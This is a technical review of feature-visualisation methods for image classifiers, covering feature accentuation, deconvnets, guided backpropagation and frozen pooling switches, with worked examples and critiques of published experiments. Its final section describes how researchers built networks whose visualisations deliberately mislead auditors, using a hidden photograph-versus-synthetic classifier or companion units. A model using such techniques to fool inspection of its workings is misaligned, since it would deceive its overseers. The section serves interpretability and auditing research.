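No published study appears to have tested the full procedure, which starts from an input, adds fresh noise in every run and measures the displacement. The closest method, *Feature Accentuation*, starts from a photograph and uses the random crops and noise of MACO. It applies 16 random transformations at every step to make the image robust, so its noise is not used to compare independent runs.

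Work on one-dimensional signals and scans does not fill the gap. *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (2024) applies activation maximisation to single-variable time series and cites earlier applications to acceleration and electrophysiology data. Sagar mentions starting from an input, but started from random images for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

| Study | Data | Seeds | How the researchers compared results |
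|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, multifaceted method | Photographs | Single photographs, blends and averages | By eye |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, caricaturisation | Photographs | Unaltered photograph | By eye |
| Soomro and colleagues | Speech | Noise or unaltered recordings | Listener ratings and a second network |
| Truong and colleagues | Brain activity | Noise | Power spectra |
| Sagar | Brain scans | Random images | By eye |

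The case for adding noise to an input therefore rests on how max pooling passes gradients and on experiments that tested only parts of the procedure. How often this method keeps a pattern in place in a large trained network is unknown. A simple, direct test would be to run 20 searches from plain noise and 20 from the photograph with added noise, for the same units and photographs, and compare the displacements. The unaltered photograph needs only one run per unit. If the pattern's position varies as much with the noisy photographs as with plain noise, the starting photograph has not fixed it.

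## Keeping the image close to the input during optimisation

Starting the search from a photograph sets only the initial image. The objective does not refer to the photograph, so the image can drift towards any optimum the gradient leads to. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues report in *Feature Accentuation* that a learning rate suited to searches from noise can carry the image far from the photograph in the first few steps, and that it then never returns. Smaller steps only slow the drift, whereas a penalty on the image's distance from the photograph counteracts it at every step.

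The six-pixel row shows how a penalty breaks ties among optima. Suppose the seed is 0, 1, 2, −1, 0, 0, with its pattern at position 2 and a pooled response of 6. Each of the three changes in the table doubles the response to 12.

| | Strengthen the pattern in place | Add a new copy at position 1 | Move the pattern to position 1 and strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 0, 2, 4, −2, 0, 0 | 2, 5, 0, −1, 0, 0 | 2, 4, −2, 0, 0, 0 |
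| Distance from the seed in pixels | 2.45 | 4.90 | 5.48 |
| Distance in the response map | 6.08 | 12.17 | 13.60 |
| Distance after max pooling | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A penalty on distance from the input favours the original position when distance is measured in pixels or in the response map, because strengthening the existing pattern is the smallest of the three changes. When distance is measured after pooling, all three changes are equally far from the input, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them.

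### How feature accentuation works

Feature accentuation starts from a photograph x₀ and combines an ordinary target with a penalty on distance in a hidden layer:

z* = arg max over z of [ f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ‖f_ℓ(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖ ]

As in MACO, F⁻¹ turns spatial frequencies, here z, into an image. The target f_v is a layer's activations multiplied by a direction v, which can select one unit, a channel, a class score or a mixture of units. The penalty compares the image's activations f_ℓ with the photograph's, usually in an earlier layer than the target. Both terms use the same random transformation τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

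The search has to start from the frequencies of the photograph, z = F(x₀). The formula in the paper has F⁻¹(x₀) instead, which must be a slip, because the image is F⁻¹(z). The full version also multiplies each frequency by a weight that favours coarse detail, so the user has to divide the starting frequencies by the same weights to get the photograph back.

Hamblin and colleagues compared this description of the image with two others. Changing the pixels directly mostly added adversarial noise. MACO, using magnitudes from the photograph instead of an average over many images, gave slightly noisier results with less contrast, and they suspect that it restricts the search too much. Describing the image by its frequencies also lets changes spread beyond the receptive field, but these changes increase a penalty that covers the whole map, so the penalty should reduce them.

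The search averages the objective over 16 random transformations at each step, mainly crops. The photograph must be transformed in the same way as the image, or the penalty will include differences caused only by the shift. Suppose half the views move the six-pixel image one pixel to the left while the seed stays where it is. The image with the smallest average squared distance from the seed is then 0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0, which blurs together two copies of the seed one pixel apart. If the seed is shifted with the image, an image identical to the seed has zero distance in every view.

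Matching corrects only the penalty. The target still receives a different part of the canvas in every crop, which matters most for a single unit. The crops ranged from 5% to 99% of the image's width for class scores, but Hamblin and colleagues had to raise the minimum to 60% for single units. Even then, the region a unit receives can shift by up to 40% of the width, so an overlay of one unit would probably benefit from even larger crops.

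They also tried adding noise to both images at every step. Moderate noise tended to concentrate the changes in fewer areas, while strong noise let the penalty dominate and left the photograph looking the same. The method worked well without noise.

### Where to measure the distance

The pixel distance between two images does not depend on how their differences are arranged. For example, the striped row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 is 1.73 from both a dark row of six zeros and a light row of six ones, while the two plain rows are 2.45 from each other. Comparing the outputs of an edge filter (1, −1) instead reverses the order of these distances. The filter gives zero everywhere on both plain rows, so the distance between them is zero, while the striped row is 2.24 from either.

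*Feature Accentuation* uses the same comparison, with grey images, to explain why a pixel penalty produces faint patterns across the whole picture. Slight changes to many pixels raise the response while adding little to the pixel distance. The early layers contain edge detectors, so a penalty there is large for faint new edges, especially on a plain background. Strengthening edges already in the photograph raises the response more for the same penalty. In the published difference maps, the background changes form a pattern under the pixel penalty and are smooth under the early-layer penalty.

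A more recent experiment confirms that keeping the pixel distance small does little to limit changes in the response. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes image changes that are invisible to people but drastically shift the predictions of models of the visual brain. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. Models built on adversarially trained networks, which learned from deliberately altered images, were considerably more stable.

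A penalty in a late layer has the opposite weakness. When the penalty was applied in mixed5, near the end of the image classifier InceptionV1, new objects and distortions appeared across the picture. Hamblin and colleagues compare them to the distortions that appear when an image is reconstructed from deep-layer activations.

The loss of position explains at least part of this. Neighbouring units in mixed5 are 32 pixels apart, and a small part of a pattern can often move within that distance without changing the activations much. A penalty in a fully connected layer would even allow several copies of an object, as in the inversions by Mahendran and Vedaldi.

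Hamblin and colleagues mostly used mixed3a, the first named block in InceptionV1. It comes after one strided convolution and two max-pooling layers, so its units are 8 pixels apart, and small edges may still shift by a few pixels with little penalty. For other networks, they chose the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through. They based these recommendations on looking at example images. To compare layers, they tried six values of λ for each and kept the most natural-looking result, which makes the comparison fairer but also more subjective.

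### How strong to make the penalty

The penalty uses the unsquared distance, so its pull does not weaken as the image approaches the photograph. In the six-pixel example with distance in pixels, the pull always has length λ, while the gradient of the response has length ‖w‖ = 2.45. The image therefore never leaves the seed if λ is above 2.45, and the pattern grows without limit if λ is below that value. With a squared penalty, the pattern would grow by w/(2λ) and stop.

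This transition is more gradual in real networks, because the gradient of the response changes as the image changes. Hamblin and colleagues call the range in which λ visibly affects the picture the sensitive region. The picture looks like the photograph when λ is above this range, and the penalty has no visible effect when λ is below it. To find the region, a user measures the final distance between f_ℓ(x) and f_ℓ(x₀) with an extremely small and an extremely large λ, then looks for values of λ that give a distance in between.

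They tested this on 50 random photographs with InceptionV1 and VGG11, each time maximising the class with the second-highest score. The region of λ values differed between the networks but hardly between photographs, so a user can choose λ once for a given network and layer. To keep the visualisation aligned with the input, a user could reasonably start at the upper end of the region and lower λ only until the pattern becomes visible.

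### Whether the network processes the images normally

An image can look natural and still excite the target by an unusual route through the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a check for this and found that ordinary visualisations take largely different routes from photographs. The check uses path similarity, the correlation between the activations that two images produce in the same layer:

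S_ℓ = average over pairs (i, j) of ρ(a_ℓ,i , a_ℓ,j)

Here a_ℓ,i is the list of activations in layer ℓ for image i, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. Computing S_ℓ for every layer shows where two groups of images begin to differ.

Hamblin and colleagues took 1,751 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, all of which InceptionV1 had classified correctly, and strengthened the correct class in each. They used λ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with 100 steps per image and the penalty in mixed3a. They then compared each result with photographs of the same class, excluding its seed because that correlation would be high anyway.

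Without the penalty, path similarity fell towards that of ordinary visualisations. A strong penalty kept it high in the early layers but lowered it in the later ones. With a moderate penalty, the visualisations were on average more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. Hamblin and colleagues call these images "super-natural".

The last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the method is meant to exaggerate typical features, and doing so should raise the score above the natural level. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an unrelated individual part of equal variance. The activations for two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the common part in one of them raises the correlation to 0.63, although no photograph produces such activations.

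Path similarity is a weak test of alignment because the photographs of a class show their objects in different places, so an image can score highly even if the pattern has moved from its position in the seed. Similarity to the seed kept rising with λ, while similarity to the class was highest at a moderate λ. Hamblin and colleagues note that the images with the highest similarity to the class follow paths found in other photographs, and not necessarily those of their own seed. Changing the penalty layer changed path similarity only slightly, even though images made with the penalty at a late layer looked clearly distorted.

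A separate check replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. An explanation that stayed the same would reveal little about what the network had learned. The check used one photograph of a junco, a small bird, and four target classes. The accentuated images first moved towards seemingly random targets, then stopped changing as the penalty came to dominate.

### The test with human participants

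Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict what a unit responds to. They chose 50 random units in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, they selected a photograph patch that excited it strongly but produced activations in that layer as different as possible from those of the unit's best patch. Participants had to choose which of two other patches would excite the unit more. Both had activations similar to those of the selected patch, but one left the unit at zero.

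One group saw the accentuated version of the selected patch, another saw the unit's best patch from the dataset, and a third saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Mean accuracy | Standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper reports p = .021 from a two-sample t-test in favour of accentuation, but neither the main text nor the appendix on the experiment specifies whether the comparison is with dataset examples or with no explanation. This matters because the gap is 2.5 percentage points in one case and 8.1 in the other.

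The standard errors do not establish whether the gaps are due to chance. They are calculated as √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the accuracy and n the number of participants in the group, as if each participant had answered only one question. With errors that large, even the 8.1-point gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25). If every participant answered all 50 questions independently, the errors would be about 0.7 points, and even the smaller gap would give p ≈ 0.01. Also, the group sizes (98, 97 and 98) add up to 293, but the appendix gives 298.

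At best, accentuation helped people answer about eight more questions in a hundred correctly than they would have by guessing. The design also favoured it over dataset examples, because the selected patches were deliberately unlike the unit's best patch. This is reasonable for a method meant to explain unusual cases, but the advantage may not hold for typical ones. The test used λ = 0.1, well below the non-zero values in the path experiment, so the good path similarity found there may not apply to the images participants saw. Participants also did not have to say where in the patch the pattern was.

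### Masking the parts that do not matter

Hamblin and colleagues show that a photograph can change where the target's pattern was absent and stay the same where it was present. A photograph that already shows the pattern perfectly is at a local optimum, so it does not change at all. If the photograph has nothing to do with the target, the search may have to change it a great deal, as when they push a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph most inhibits.

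They therefore add an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the original photograph contributes to the response, and use it to set the opacity of the finished image. Such maps usually scale their values separately for each photograph, so the strongest spot always appears at full strength, however weak it is. Hamblin and colleagues instead collect the values from many photographs and choose two percentiles of the whole collection, P₁ and P₂. A value u then gets the opacity

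- 0 if u ≤ P₁
- (u − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁) if u lies between them
- 1 if u ≥ P₂

If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 10, a value of 6 makes its area half visible. A photograph whose highest value is 1 stays hidden, while the usual scaling would have shown the spot with that value at full strength. Another photograph could be visible everywhere. For hidden channels, the activation map can serve as the attribution map. For class scores, the attribution map came from Grad-CAM, a standard method that combines a late layer's activations with their gradients.

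The masked images helped to interpret some misclassifications. In a photograph of archery equipment that the network labelled "chainsaw", the orange tips of the arrows turned into something like a handle and the grey shafts into a blade. However, a mask can make alignment look better than it is in an overlay. It hides a misplaced copy but does not prevent it, and a map with units 16 pixels apart is too coarse to reveal a shift of a few pixels. It is therefore safer to measure the displacement before applying the mask.

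Hamblin and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. An image may need to differ from the photograph more than the penalty allows to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature. They recommend using accentuation together with attribution maps and methods based on human concepts.

### Later tests and other ways to stay close

The main follow-up tests have used monkeys. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted models to recordings from a high-level visual area in two macaques. One model used a standard ResNet-50 and the other an adversarially trained version, and both predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. For each of ten seed photographs, they used feature accentuation to produce 11 images that should raise or lower a neuron's response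 in regular steps.

The researchers showed these images to the monkeys the next day. For the adversarially trained network, the predicted and measured responses had a mean correlation of 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second. For the standard network, the correlations were 0.470 and 0.308. The images from the standard network seemed to emphasise hair and fur, while those from the adversarially trained network emphasised the outlines of faces. The results come from five recording sites in each monkey. Three of the researchers had worked on the original method.

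Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment with five macaques and ten networks, including vision transformers. Adversarially trained networks again produced the images that controlled the neurons best. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation. Fine detail varies little between natural photographs, so a model can give it the wrong weight and still predict well. Accentuation follows those weights directly, so it adds fine patterns that do not affect the neuron. The researchers call for accentuation that stays closer to natural images.

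These experiments show that accentuated images can reveal differences between models that ordinary photographs do not. The test measures how well a model matches a neuron, so an accentuated image may represent the standard network accurately even if that network scores poorly. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how far accentuated patterns lie from the originals.

Choosing the optimisation target from a photograph can also tie the visualisation to it without a distance penalty. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) select the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction and maximise them jointly, using MACO. When they did this without a sparse autoencoder, ResNet-50 gave 92% of the resulting images the same label as the original photographs. This method keeps the content related to the photograph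 but does not preserve its layout.

Counterfactual images, the closest alternative to accentuation, show how a photograph would have to change for a network to assign it to another class. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats any image explanation as such a change, by adding it to the photograph and bringing the result back into the permitted range. According to Hamblin and colleagues, before feature accentuation, convincing counterfactuals required either an adversarially trained network or a generative model to guide the search. Adversarial training avoids details that a generator could add, but it produces a different network, whose images do not explain a standard network already in use.

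## Reusing the pooling positions recorded from the input

Even with a seed or a distance penalty, the winning positions in the pooling windows can change as the image changes. A more direct way to keep a pattern in place is to run the photograph through the network once, store the winning positions (the "switches"), and send information back only through them.

### The deconvolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used stored switches, the recorded pooling positions, in a deconvolutional network (deconvnet), which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. They criticised activation maximisation for needing a carefully chosen starting image and for not showing which variations a unit tolerates. Instead, they found the nine ImageNet validation photographs that activated a channel most and separately reconstructed the pattern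 that caused each response.

To draw one response, the user sets all the other activations in the layer to zero and repeats three operations down to the pixels:

- Unpooling puts each value back at the position that the switch recorded and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
- Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
- Filtering lays a copy of the layer's filter at each remaining position, multiplied by the value there. Mathematically, this is convolution with the transposed filter.

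The five-by-five image below contains two copies of the diagonal pattern from the first worked example, and the filter and bias are unchanged. A unit in the next layer has a weight of 2 on the top left pooled unit and −1 on the bottom right one, so its response is 2 − 1 = 1.

```
image            response map     pooled map

0 1 0 0 0        0 1 0 0          1 0
0 0 1 0 0        0 0 0 0          0 1
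0 0 1 0 0        0 0 1 0
0 0 0 1 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0

sent back        unpooled         rectified        filtered

 2  0            0 2  0 0         0 2 0 0          0  2 -2  0  0
 0 -1            0 0  0 0         0 0 0 0          0 -2  2  0  0
                 0 0 -1 0         0 0 0 0          0  0  0  0  0
                 0 0  0 0         0 0 0 0          0  0  0  0  0

0  0  0  0  0
```

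In the top left window, the maximum was in the upper right corner, so the switch puts the value back there. A program without switches that always used the window's top left corner would draw the pattern one pixel too far left. Rectification removes the second pattern, which lowers the unit's response.

The photographs that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the channel responded to grass in the background. To check the location, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph. The channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the area shown in the deconvnet picture. This is good evidence that the deconvnet picture shows the right area, but not that the channel depends on the details drawn there.

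### Guided backpropagation and missing switches

A network without max pooling has no switches to store. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained such a network on ImageNet, with stride-2 convolutions in place of pooling. The deconvnet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explain that no single image excites a higher-layer unit most, so a reasonable visualisation has to depend on a particular input.

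Their solution, guided backpropagation, takes this information from the ReLUs. Write y for a ReLU's input when the photograph runs through the network, and R for the signal that comes back to it from above. A bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not. The signal that continues downwards is

- R·[y > 0] for the ordinary gradient
- R·[R > 0] for the deconvnet
- R·[y > 0]·[R > 0] for guided backpropagation

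The difference appears on the small grid if the unit also has a weight of 1 on the top right pooled unit, whose window contains no pattern. The table shows how strongly each method draws the pattern in each window. The last column gives the unit's response to each picture after scaling the picture to norm 1. This response is computed with the switches and ReLUs fixed as they were for the input, and it excludes the constant from the biases.

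| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4.47 |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The deconvnet draws a pattern in the top right window although the image has none there. All four responses in that window are zero, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines the pattern's position. Guided backpropagation draws no pattern there because the ReLUs in that window were inactive.

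Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with two-by-two max pooling to compare the methods with and without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, while the deconvnet failed completely without switches. They caution that adding pooling only after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. In a network trained with max pooling, guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

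A later comparison suggests that the ReLU pattern is only a partial substitute for the switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that guided backpropagation still produced recognisable outlines when they ignored the switches and put each value back at the centre of its window, so the switches contribute little to the sharpness of a picture. But the switches carry a good deal of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a layer's output together with the switches, the ReLU pattern or both. The error was 36% lower with the switches than with the ReLU pattern, and adding the ReLU pattern to the switches reduced it by another 15%.

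### Freezing the switches during activation maximisation

The same stored positions can serve in a full search. At every step, each pooling layer passes on the value at its stored position instead of the largest value. For one filter and one pooling window, the target changes from the maximum over all positions to

f(x) = w_s·x

where s is the position that won for the input. Among images of norm 1, the earlier argument now gives a single optimum, the copy w_s/‖w‖. The table shows the result for the filter (1, 2, −1) when the input has its pattern at position 2.

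| Copy at position | Ordinary max pooling | Switch frozen at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.449 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.449 | 2.449 |
| 3 | 2.449 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.449 | −0.408 |

The gradient is always w_2, so the search ends at position 2 even when it starts from random noise. If there is a ReLU before the pooling, starting from noise can make the response at the stored position negative, and the search then receives no gradient. Starting from the input avoids this.

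Frozen switches also hold separate parts in place. In the earlier example with two pooling windows, only the input's arrangement of the two copies remains an optimum. If that is one of the two weaker arrangements, keeping the input's layout reduces the response by 9%.

Jitter works poorly with frozen switches because it moves the image while the stored positions stay fixed. With shifts of 0 and 1 pixel, the best image for the example is 0, 1, 3, 1, −1, 0, 0, which is a blur of two neighbouring copies.

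Freezing the ReLUs as well leaves only fixed operations. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a ReLU network as a product of its weight matrices and ReLU masks, which are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Adding a matrix S for each pooling layer, which selects the stored positions, gives for two layers

g = W₁ᵀ M₁ S₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ M₂ v

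where W are the weights, M the masks, and v picks out the target. None of these matrices changes during the search, so the response is g·x plus a constant. The best image of norm ρ is

x* = ρg/‖g‖

which is the gradient at the photograph, rescaled. The search is unnecessary, because one forward and one backward pass give the answer. Unlike the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, x* keeps the gradient's sign and can therefore show bright and dark parts of a pattern.

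Freezing the ReLUs also works for average pooling, which has no switches. In the six-pixel row, it leaves the single copy at position 2 as the only optimum, so noise can no longer lead the search to the wider patterns.

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation use the same recorded pooling positions but discard negative signals, so their pictures are generally not optima of the frozen network. The table for the small grid shows the loss in response.

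A user can check a finished image by running it through the ordinary network. If every stored position still clearly holds the maximum in its pooling region, the frozen and ordinary networks respond identically to all nearby images, so the image is also a local optimum of the ordinary network. If many of the maxima are elsewhere, the image may show a pattern that produces a strong response only in the frozen network.

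### The objection that the geometry is copied

In their work on natural pre-images, Mahendran and Vedaldi object that the deconvnet copies the pattern's layout from the input instead of inferring it from the network's output. The picture therefore reflects the positions of the pooling maxima, which the output does not contain.

A deep network can record a lot of such information. For an input 224 pixels wide, VGG-16 has about 1.5 million pooling windows across its channels and layers. Each switch records one of four positions, which takes two bits, so the switches can hold about 3 million bits in total. The photograph takes 1.2 million bits at eight bits per colour value. Neighbouring switches carry much of the same information, and a single unit uses only some of them, but they could easily hold the outlines of the photograph.

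Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the switches and ReLU patterns to the phases of an image's spatial frequencies. Keeping the phases and randomising the magnitudes leaves the image's outlines recognisable. Their examples of such images look much like the pictures from a deconvnet.

A picture that copies its position from a photograph cannot show which positions a unit tolerates. This does not matter if the researcher wants to see what excited the unit in that particular photograph, because the method is meant to copy the position. But if the picture also copies its content from the photograph, it no longer shows what the unit responds to.

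### Whether the pictures depend on the unit and the weights

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the choice of unit matters by keeping the switches and ReLU patterns of a photograph fixed and changing only the target. They used the most active unit, then a random one, then a random mixture of all units. The pictures hardly changed, especially in deep layers. This held for the deconvnet, the ordinary gradient and a method much like guided backpropagation.

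The last two methods did pick out the main object in a photograph, whichever unit the researchers chose. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the visualisations to separate the object from the background in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the overlap with the object's true outline (shared area divided by combined area) was 57% for the gradient, 48% for the deconvnet and 46% for a fixed blob. Stored switches can therefore put details in the right place without showing which object matters.

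Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the content of the photograph also appears. Among a large number of random filters, those that respond positively to a patch of the photograph each point partly in the direction of the patch. Their other components cancel when these filters are added together, so the sum looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation computes such a sum because it discards negative signals. In the ordinary gradient, filters with positive and negative weights cancel, which leaves noise.

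The deconvnet ignores which ReLUs were active, so in a random network without pooling it also produces noise. With max pooling, the switches mostly select positions with a positive response, so the deconvnet recovers the photograph. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a small random network. In VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat.

In the trained VGG-16, the pictures kept only some parts of the photograph, so training does affect them. It does so mainly through the convolutional layers, since randomising the fully connected layers made almost no difference. Nie and colleagues also compared the pictures for two random classes on 10,000 photographs, and found that they differed far more for the ordinary gradient than for the other two methods. This seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that even the gradient hardly changes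 with the unit. However, they judged their pictures by eye, and the gradient may stay on the same object while its pixel values change.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The gradient changed, but the pictures from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. When they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could have mistaken the picture for a sensible explanation. Its pictures resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

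Sixt and colleagues obtained similar results for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 photographs. They argue that a picture cannot faithfully explain the network's prediction if it ignores the last layer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the test, arguing that a fair comparison has to remove other influences on the pictures before attributing a difference to the model. On tasks designed to do this, guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. This weakens the case for rejecting the method on every task, but does not affect the experiments on ordinary photographs in which changing the class left the picture almost unchanged. A recent survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still lists high resolution as the main strength of both methods, although this is a doubtful advantage if the detail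 comes from the photograph.

The ordinary gradient passes the randomisation tests even though it uses the same switches as guided backpropagation, so discarding negative signals seems to do more harm than storing switches. A search with frozen switches and the true gradient should therefore still depend on the weights, but no published study appears to have tested this. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, ordinary activation maximisation avoids the problem because it starts from noise and its switches change during the search. Freezing the switches removes the second safeguard, and starting from the input also removes the first.

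A user can run two checks on a particular photograph, both using its stored switches. The first visualises another channel at the same position in the map, and the second visualises the same unit with randomised weights. If either result correlates strongly with the original visualisation, most of that visualisation probably comes from the photograph.

### Cost and use compared with the other methods

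The table assumes 100 steps per search. For the distance penalty, it also assumes the 16 views per step of feature accentuation.

| Method | Forward and backward passes | What keeps the position | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with added noise, 20 runs | 2,000 | The first winners, which can change later | Testing how firmly the input fixes the position |
| Distance penalty | About 1,600, plus forward passes for the photograph | A pull towards the photograph at every step | A natural-looking exaggeration of the photograph |
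| Frozen switches | 100, plus one forward pass for the photograph | Fixed positions in every max-pooling window | Holding small parts in place in a network with max pooling |
| Frozen switches and ReLUs | 1 | Fixed positions and a fixed set of active units | A quick, often noisy picture that depends on the weights |
| Deconvnet or guided backpropagation | 1 | Recorded switches, active ReLUs or both | A sharp picture of the relevant area, with weak evidence about the unit |

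## What an aligned visualisation does and does not show

Starting from a noisy photograph, adding a distance penalty or using stored switches can place a pattern over the right part of a photograph. If spokes appear exactly over a bicycle wheel, a user might draw the general conclusion that the unit responds most strongly to spokes in any image, or the local conclusion that the wheel caused the unit's response to this photograph. Either can be true without the other. For example, a unit that responds most strongly to spokes may have responded to a fence behind the bicycle, or the wheel may have excited a unit that responds most strongly to the curve of a tyre.

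### What the search tests

Testing the general claim requires many images, and testing the local claim requires altering the photograph, for example by covering the wheel to measure how far the response falls. The search tests neither claim. It finds a change v that raises the response from f(x₀) to f(x₀ + v), but does not show what produced f(x₀).

The six-pixel row shows how large this gap can be. The table compares two seeds for the filter (1, 2, −1) with max pooling over four positions.

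| Seed | Responses at the four positions | Pooled response | The search adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, −1 | 6 | a copy at position 2 |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | a copy at position 2 |

The seed with the complete pattern and the seed with one faint pixel lead to exactly the same v. Only the response to each seed before the search distinguishes them, so a visualisation reported without that response cannot support a local claim.

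The position of the pattern adds little information about the photograph. A search from noise never uses the photograph, so the position may depend only on the starting noise. In a search from the photograph, the pattern forms where the photograph already gave the largest response. That position carries some information about the photograph, but a single forward pass gives the same winning positions without any search.

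The pattern landing on the main object can be weak evidence for the local claim that the object drives the unit. Suppose this happens in 95% of seeded runs if the claim is true, and in 80% if something else drives the unit, because the object fills much of the receptive field. A user who thought the claim 50% likely should then raise that to only 54% after seeing the pattern land there. These percentages are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever the pattern lands on the object about as often in both cases.

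### The cost of alignment

Matching a visualisation to one photograph limits it to optima near that photograph. The varied images that Cadena and colleagues produced for single units show how much this can leave out. Freezing the pooling switches limits the visualisation further, to one arrangement of the parts. An unaligned set of varied images is therefore better evidence than an aligned picture for a general claim about what a unit responds to.

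The picture also keeps parts of the seed that the unit ignores. If the last pixel of the six-pixel seed is 3, the row is 0, 1, 2, −1, 0, 3 and the responses are 0, 6, 0 and −4. Position 2 still has the largest response, so the gradient at the last pixel is zero. Doubling the pattern gives 0, 2, 4, −2, 0, 3. The last pixel is almost as conspicuous as the pattern but contributes nothing to the response of 12.

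Geirhos and colleagues give a more realistic example of irrelevant content. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualisation with realistic cows on grass would pass their test of internal processing without showing that the cows don't affect the unit. A search that starts from a photograph of a cow can easily produce such a picture.

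The amount of change is also a poor guide to what the photograph contained. *Feature Accentuation* turns a photograph of an iguana towards a school bus, although the photograph inhibits that class, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the animal. A photograph already at an optimum hardly changes, so the same viewer might wrongly conclude that it contains nothing relevant.

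A photograph can also stay the same because the penalty is too strong or an inactive ReLU blocks the gradient. The response before the search helps to tell these cases apart.

| Response before the search | Little change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| High compared with other photographs | The photograph is probably near an optimum | The search strengthened an existing pattern or replaced it with another |
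| Low compared with other photographs | The penalty or an inactive ReLU probably stopped the search | The search probably introduced the pattern |

### Networks built to mislead

An optimised image can also misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs in general. To prove this, Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations show whatever the builder chooses. In one example, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and three further units:

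B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant. For a photograph, B is zero and A responds exactly like the feather unit. For a synthetic image, C is zero and A responds like the doughnut unit. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, although doughnuts in photographs have no effect on A.

They trained the classifier on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of searches that started from noise. It correctly classified 99.5% of new images. Using one such circuit for each class output of InceptionV1, they could give every class the visualisation of another class, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the search produce the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter in the shape of that painting.

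A second design needs no classifier. It works because activation maximisation usually produces much higher activations than any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues gave each unit in one layer of ResNet-50 a companion unit that stays at zero for photographs and becomes active only above the range of activations that photographs produce. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

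This design also produced misleading visualisations when the search started from a photograph, so a natural starting image does not protect against it. Stopping the search before the response exceeds the range that photographs produce might. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar defence, but they expect that someone who knew about it could adapt the manipulation. The practical risk is greatest when an auditor relies on visualisations of a network that someone else trained.

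### Ordinary networks

Most networks contain no such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also measured path similarity in an unmodified InceptionV1. They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

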